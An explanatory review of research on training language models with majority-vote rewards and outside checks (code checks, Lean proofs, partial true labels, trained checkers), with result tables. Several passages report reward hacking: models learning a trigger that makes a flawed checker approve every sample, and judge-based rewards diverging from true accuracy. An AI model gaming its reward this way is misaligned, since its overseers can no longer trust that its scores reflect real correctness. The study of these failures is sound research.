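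The method failed when the checks came from a coding model with half a billion parameters. A model of the same size averaged 14.3% with these checks and 15.7% with plain TTRL. Many of the programs just printed the sample's own answer, so running them added no outside information about whether that answer was correct.

### Why a weak check helps as a weight but not as a filter

The successful checks were also surprisingly inaccurate. Liao and colleagues report the checks' precision (the share of approved samples that are correct), accuracy and true-positive rate. The other values in the table follow from these three.

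| Trained model | Correct before checking | Correct among approved | T | F | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 13% | 25% | 51.5% | 23.5% | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20% | 39% | 59.1% | 23.1% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 38% | 40.7% | 16.4% | 0.24 |

A precision of 25% means that three out of four approved samples are wrong, mainly because only 13% of the samples were right to begin with. Approval still nearly doubles the chance that a sample is correct. The check's J of 0.28 is about the same as the lenient checker's in the earlier example.

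Liao and colleagues also tried a hard filter, which counts only the approved samples, and found it less reliable than a moderate weight. The filter throws away about half of the correct samples and lets a few approvals decide the vote. Suppose nine samples give the right answer and three share a wrong one, and the check approves one of the nine and two of the three. With the filter, the wrong answer wins by two votes to one. If each approved sample instead counts as five votes and each of the others as one, the right answer wins by 5 + 8 = 13 votes to 10 + 1 = 11.

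The best weight depends on the checker's error rates. Suppose two answers compete, the model gives the right one $r$ times as often as the wrong one, and the checker's errors are random. Comparing how probable the samples would be if either answer were right gives a weight for verified samples of

$$\omega = \frac{\ln r + \ln\frac{T}{F}}{\ln r + \ln\frac{1-T}{1-F}}$$

If the check is uninformative, T equals F and the weight is 1, as in an ordinary vote. With the rates for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the best weight is about 6 when $r$ is 2 and about 3 when $r$ is 3. As the check improves, the denominator shrinks to zero, where an unverified sample is no longer evidence for its answer. That justifies a hard filter, as it would with the strict checker when $r$ is 2.

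The exact weight mattered little, since a weight of 2 came within 0.4 points of a weight of 5. Systematic errors are more of a concern, because if the coding model misreads a problem the same way every time, it multiplies the votes for the same wrong answer.

### Requiring a proof

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu et al., 2026) requires a formal proof before the majority answer earns a reward. The model writes eight samples per problem, and only the most common answer is checked. One language model translates the problem and this answer into a formal statement, another judges whether the translation is faithful, and a third tries up to 16 times to prove the statement. If the proof checker, Lean, accepts a proof, the samples with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

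They trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems and tested them on nine benchmarks, five in maths and four in programming, instruction following and general knowledge. The table shows the averages.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Language model judge | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |
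| Majority vote with proof | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| True answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

The proof method matches training on true answers less closely than the averages suggest. For Qwen2.5-7B, training on true answers scored 1.5 points higher on the maths benchmarks, and the proof method made up the difference on the other benchmarks. The proof method also had a lot of outside help, because each of its three checking models has 32 billion parameters, at least four times as many as the models being trained.

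A missing proof doesn't show that an answer is wrong, since the translation or the proof search may have failed. When no proof is found, Chen and colleagues slightly penalize the majority answer and score the other answers by their popularity among the losing samples. Suppose four of eight samples share the unproved answer, three share another and one stands alone. With the settings of the main experiments, the advantages are about −0.02 for the majority, +0.84 for the runner-up and −2.42 for the lone answer. This fallback is another vote, so it adds no outside information. It probably helps by keeping the model's answers varied. When samples without a proof earned nothing instead, the averages fell by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

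Another variant rewarded the majority answer even when no proof was found. It scored 0.4 to 7.3 points lower than plain voting, and Chen and colleagues conclude that rewarding unproved majorities speeds up collapse. But the two methods are identical by their formulas, because the majority answer earns a reward of 1 whether or not the proof succeeds. The difference must come from chance or from an unreported difference in the code, so gaps of a point or two in the table are weak evidence.

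An ordinary training step took about 100 seconds. Checking 128 new answers with proofs added about 200 seconds, compared with 80 for the language model judge. This added time falls as training continues, because the system stores its verdicts and the same answers recur. Checking the two or three most common answers instead of only the most common one did not improve accuracy.

Fewer proof attempts may also be enough. A single attempt confirmed only about 30% of the right answers and 16 attempts confirmed nearly 90%, but accuracy on validation problems ended up about the same. A check can miss many right answers without much harm, as long as it rarely approves a wrong one.

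### What a proof leaves unchecked

Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the original question. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest positive number divisible by both 4 and 6, which is 12. If the formal statement only requires the answer to be divisible by both, Lean will accept a valid proof for 24.

Such errors explain why only 84.5% of the answers that passed Chen and colleagues' proof checks were correct, compared with 75.9% of those the judge accepted. The judge accepted more of the correct answers, 96.1% against 88.0% for the proof method. If about 51% of majority answers are correct, as at the start of training, these figures imply a J of about 0.71 for proofs and 0.64 for the judge. The proof method's advantage is smaller than one might expect, and it depends entirely on language models translating the problems well.

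Harder problems are also harder to translate. The translating model produced a valid Lean statement for 95.4% of MATH-500 problems but only 66.7% of those from AIME 2025, and a valid statement can still differ in meaning from the original problem. Even published formal problems contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including statements that are trivially true and others that are impossible to prove.

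### Buying true answers for a fifth of the problems

A developer could obtain the true answers to some problems and use votes for the rest. Wang and colleagues tried this with true answers for 20% of the problems. Choosing those problems at random did not help, and the models still collapsed. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
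|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes, plus true answers for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Votes, plus true answers where they change training most | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE, the practical method | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for all problems | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Random labelling mostly selects problems where the vote is already right. If 30% of votes are wrong, true answers for a random 20% of problems reduce that share to 24%, whereas perfect targeting would reduce it to 10%. Finding wrong votes is not enough either. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues labelled only problems with wrong votes, chosen at random, and training still collapsed.

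The choice that worked best in that experiment was based on how much the true answer would change GRPO's advantages. If $A$ is the list of advantages from the true answer and $\tilde{A}$ the list from the vote, the measure is the distance between them:

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2$$

For a group of eight samples in which four share the winning answer, the distances are:

| Situation | Distance |
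|---|---|
| The vote is right | 0 |
| The vote is wrong and no sample is right | 2.8 |
| The vote is wrong and one sample is right | 4.7 |
| The vote is wrong and three samples are right | 5.3 |

Knowing the true answer helps most when some samples are right but a wrong answer gets more votes. If no sample is right, every sample gets a reward of zero, so the true answer only prevents the model from learning the wrong one. This may be why choosing the problems with the most scattered answers also failed, since the samples for those problems often don't include the right answer.

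The distance can't be computed without the true answer, so CARE predicts the distance. Two small neural networks, trained on the true answers obtained so far, estimate whether a vote is right and how many of the losing samples are correct. CARE keeps the 10% or 25% of votes that look most reliable, obtains true answers for the 20% of problems with the largest predicted distance, and discards the rest.

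Much of CARE's advantage probably comes from discarding votes. It beat the version in the third row, which chose problems by the actual distance but kept all the remaining votes. When Wang and colleagues trained on the bought answers alone, even the random 20% did better than the same answers combined with votes. Targeting also helped, because CARE did worse when it chose randomly among the problems whose votes it considered unreliable.

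CARE also worked outside maths. On logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 3.6% when trained with majority votes, 6.4% with random labelling and 21.0% with CARE. The CARE result was about the same as training with all the true answers.

### Using a true checker on some steps

Outside checks can also be limited to certain training steps. In their arithmetic task with planted flaws, Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with an exact one at regular intervals. Where the flaw had caused a plateau, using the exact checker on one step in ten was enough for the model to keep improving, though more slowly than with exact checks throughout. Where the flaw had caused a collapse, the model needed the exact checker on every second step. With less frequent exact checks, it still collapsed, though a little later.

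In most cases, the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so the flawed checker approved every sample. The advantages on its steps therefore fell to zero, and all later learning came from the exact steps. A flaw that causes collapse is harder to fix because the flawed steps undo what the models learn from the exact steps.

The same schedule might not fix majority voting. A model that has learned to trigger rewards from a flawed checker can still give different answers to a sum, so an exact checker can give those answers different rewards. With majority voting, once every sample earns a reward, all the samples agree. An exact check then also gives them all the same reward, and the model learns nothing from it.

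### Checkers trained on labelled data

A developer can also use the labels to train a checker, which can then assess any number of new samples. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) observe in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* that a model often can't find the flaw in a solution until it sees a correct one. They had Qwen3-8B criticize solutions with access to the reference solution, and trained a copy to give the same feedback without it. They also rewarded the copy for correct verdicts.

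They then froze this checker and placed it in another model's training loop. The model attempts a problem, reads the checker's feedback and revises its solution. It earns a reward if the final answer matches the answer key. The table shows pass@1 on hard maths problems. In the middle row, the model wrote its own feedback.

| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, until it stopped improving | 23.7% | 30.4% |
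| Continued with the model's own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Continued with the trained checker's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Further ordinary training brought no improvement. Most of the gain on first attempts came from practice at revising, since the model's own feedback helped nearly as much as the trained checker's. The checker mattered more over many rounds. All three versions used the full answer key for rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that a trained checker can replace labels.

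It seems safe to use a trained checker for feedback if the reward comes from the answer key. The feedback can still mislead the model, but the model gets no reward for fooling the checker. A trained checker that supplies the reward is easier to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the reward from a fine-tuned judge diverged from true accuracy after about 450 steps. In another study, training against a model that scores reasoning steps reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 71.1% to 31.2%. The researchers avoided this by using the scoring model only when every sample in a group had failed the ordinary check.

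A checker's reward can be designed to prevent some failures. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a model to check the steps of ordinary written proofs, using labels that come partly from Lean. The model's reward is T(1 − F), where T is the share of correct steps it accepts and F is the share of wrong steps it accepts. A checker that accepts every step therefore gets no reward on a proof that contains an error.

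### Where a check is worth most

Developers don't need outside checks for problems on which the model already favours the right answer, because more samples will do. *Label-free steering* (2026) gives a bound for questions with any number of possible answers. If there are $K$ answers and the right one is more probable than every other by at least $\Delta$, a vote among $G$ samples fails with a probability of at most

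$$(K-1)\,e^{-G\Delta^2/2}$$

In the earlier example with 15 possible answers, $\Delta$ is 0.25, so 256 samples reduce the bound to 0.5%. The bound doesn't apply when the model's most likely answer is wrong, and only outside information can correct that error.

For most wrong majority votes, a check can only prevent harm, because no sample in the group is right. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, this was true of 78% to 85% of the groups with a wrong majority. For those groups, a test that takes little effort and makes training skip doubtful votes would provide most of the benefit. True answers help more on problems where the model sometimes succeeds but usually makes the same mistake.

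Early checks are also likely to help more than late ones, because TTRL can eliminate right answers early, and knowing the true answer is then no help because there are no right samples left to reinforce. Even with proofs, the share of problems on which a right answer lost the vote fell from a peak of 9.3% to 5.4% by step 400, though in that run this was mainly because right answers had started to win.

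These conclusions rest mostly on maths and logic problems with short answers, and on models with at most 14 billion parameters. Larger models may need fewer checks because their votes are more often right, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to translate into a program or a formal statement. Neither kind of check can assess essays or medical advice, for which expert labels are expensive and a cheap substitute would save the most.
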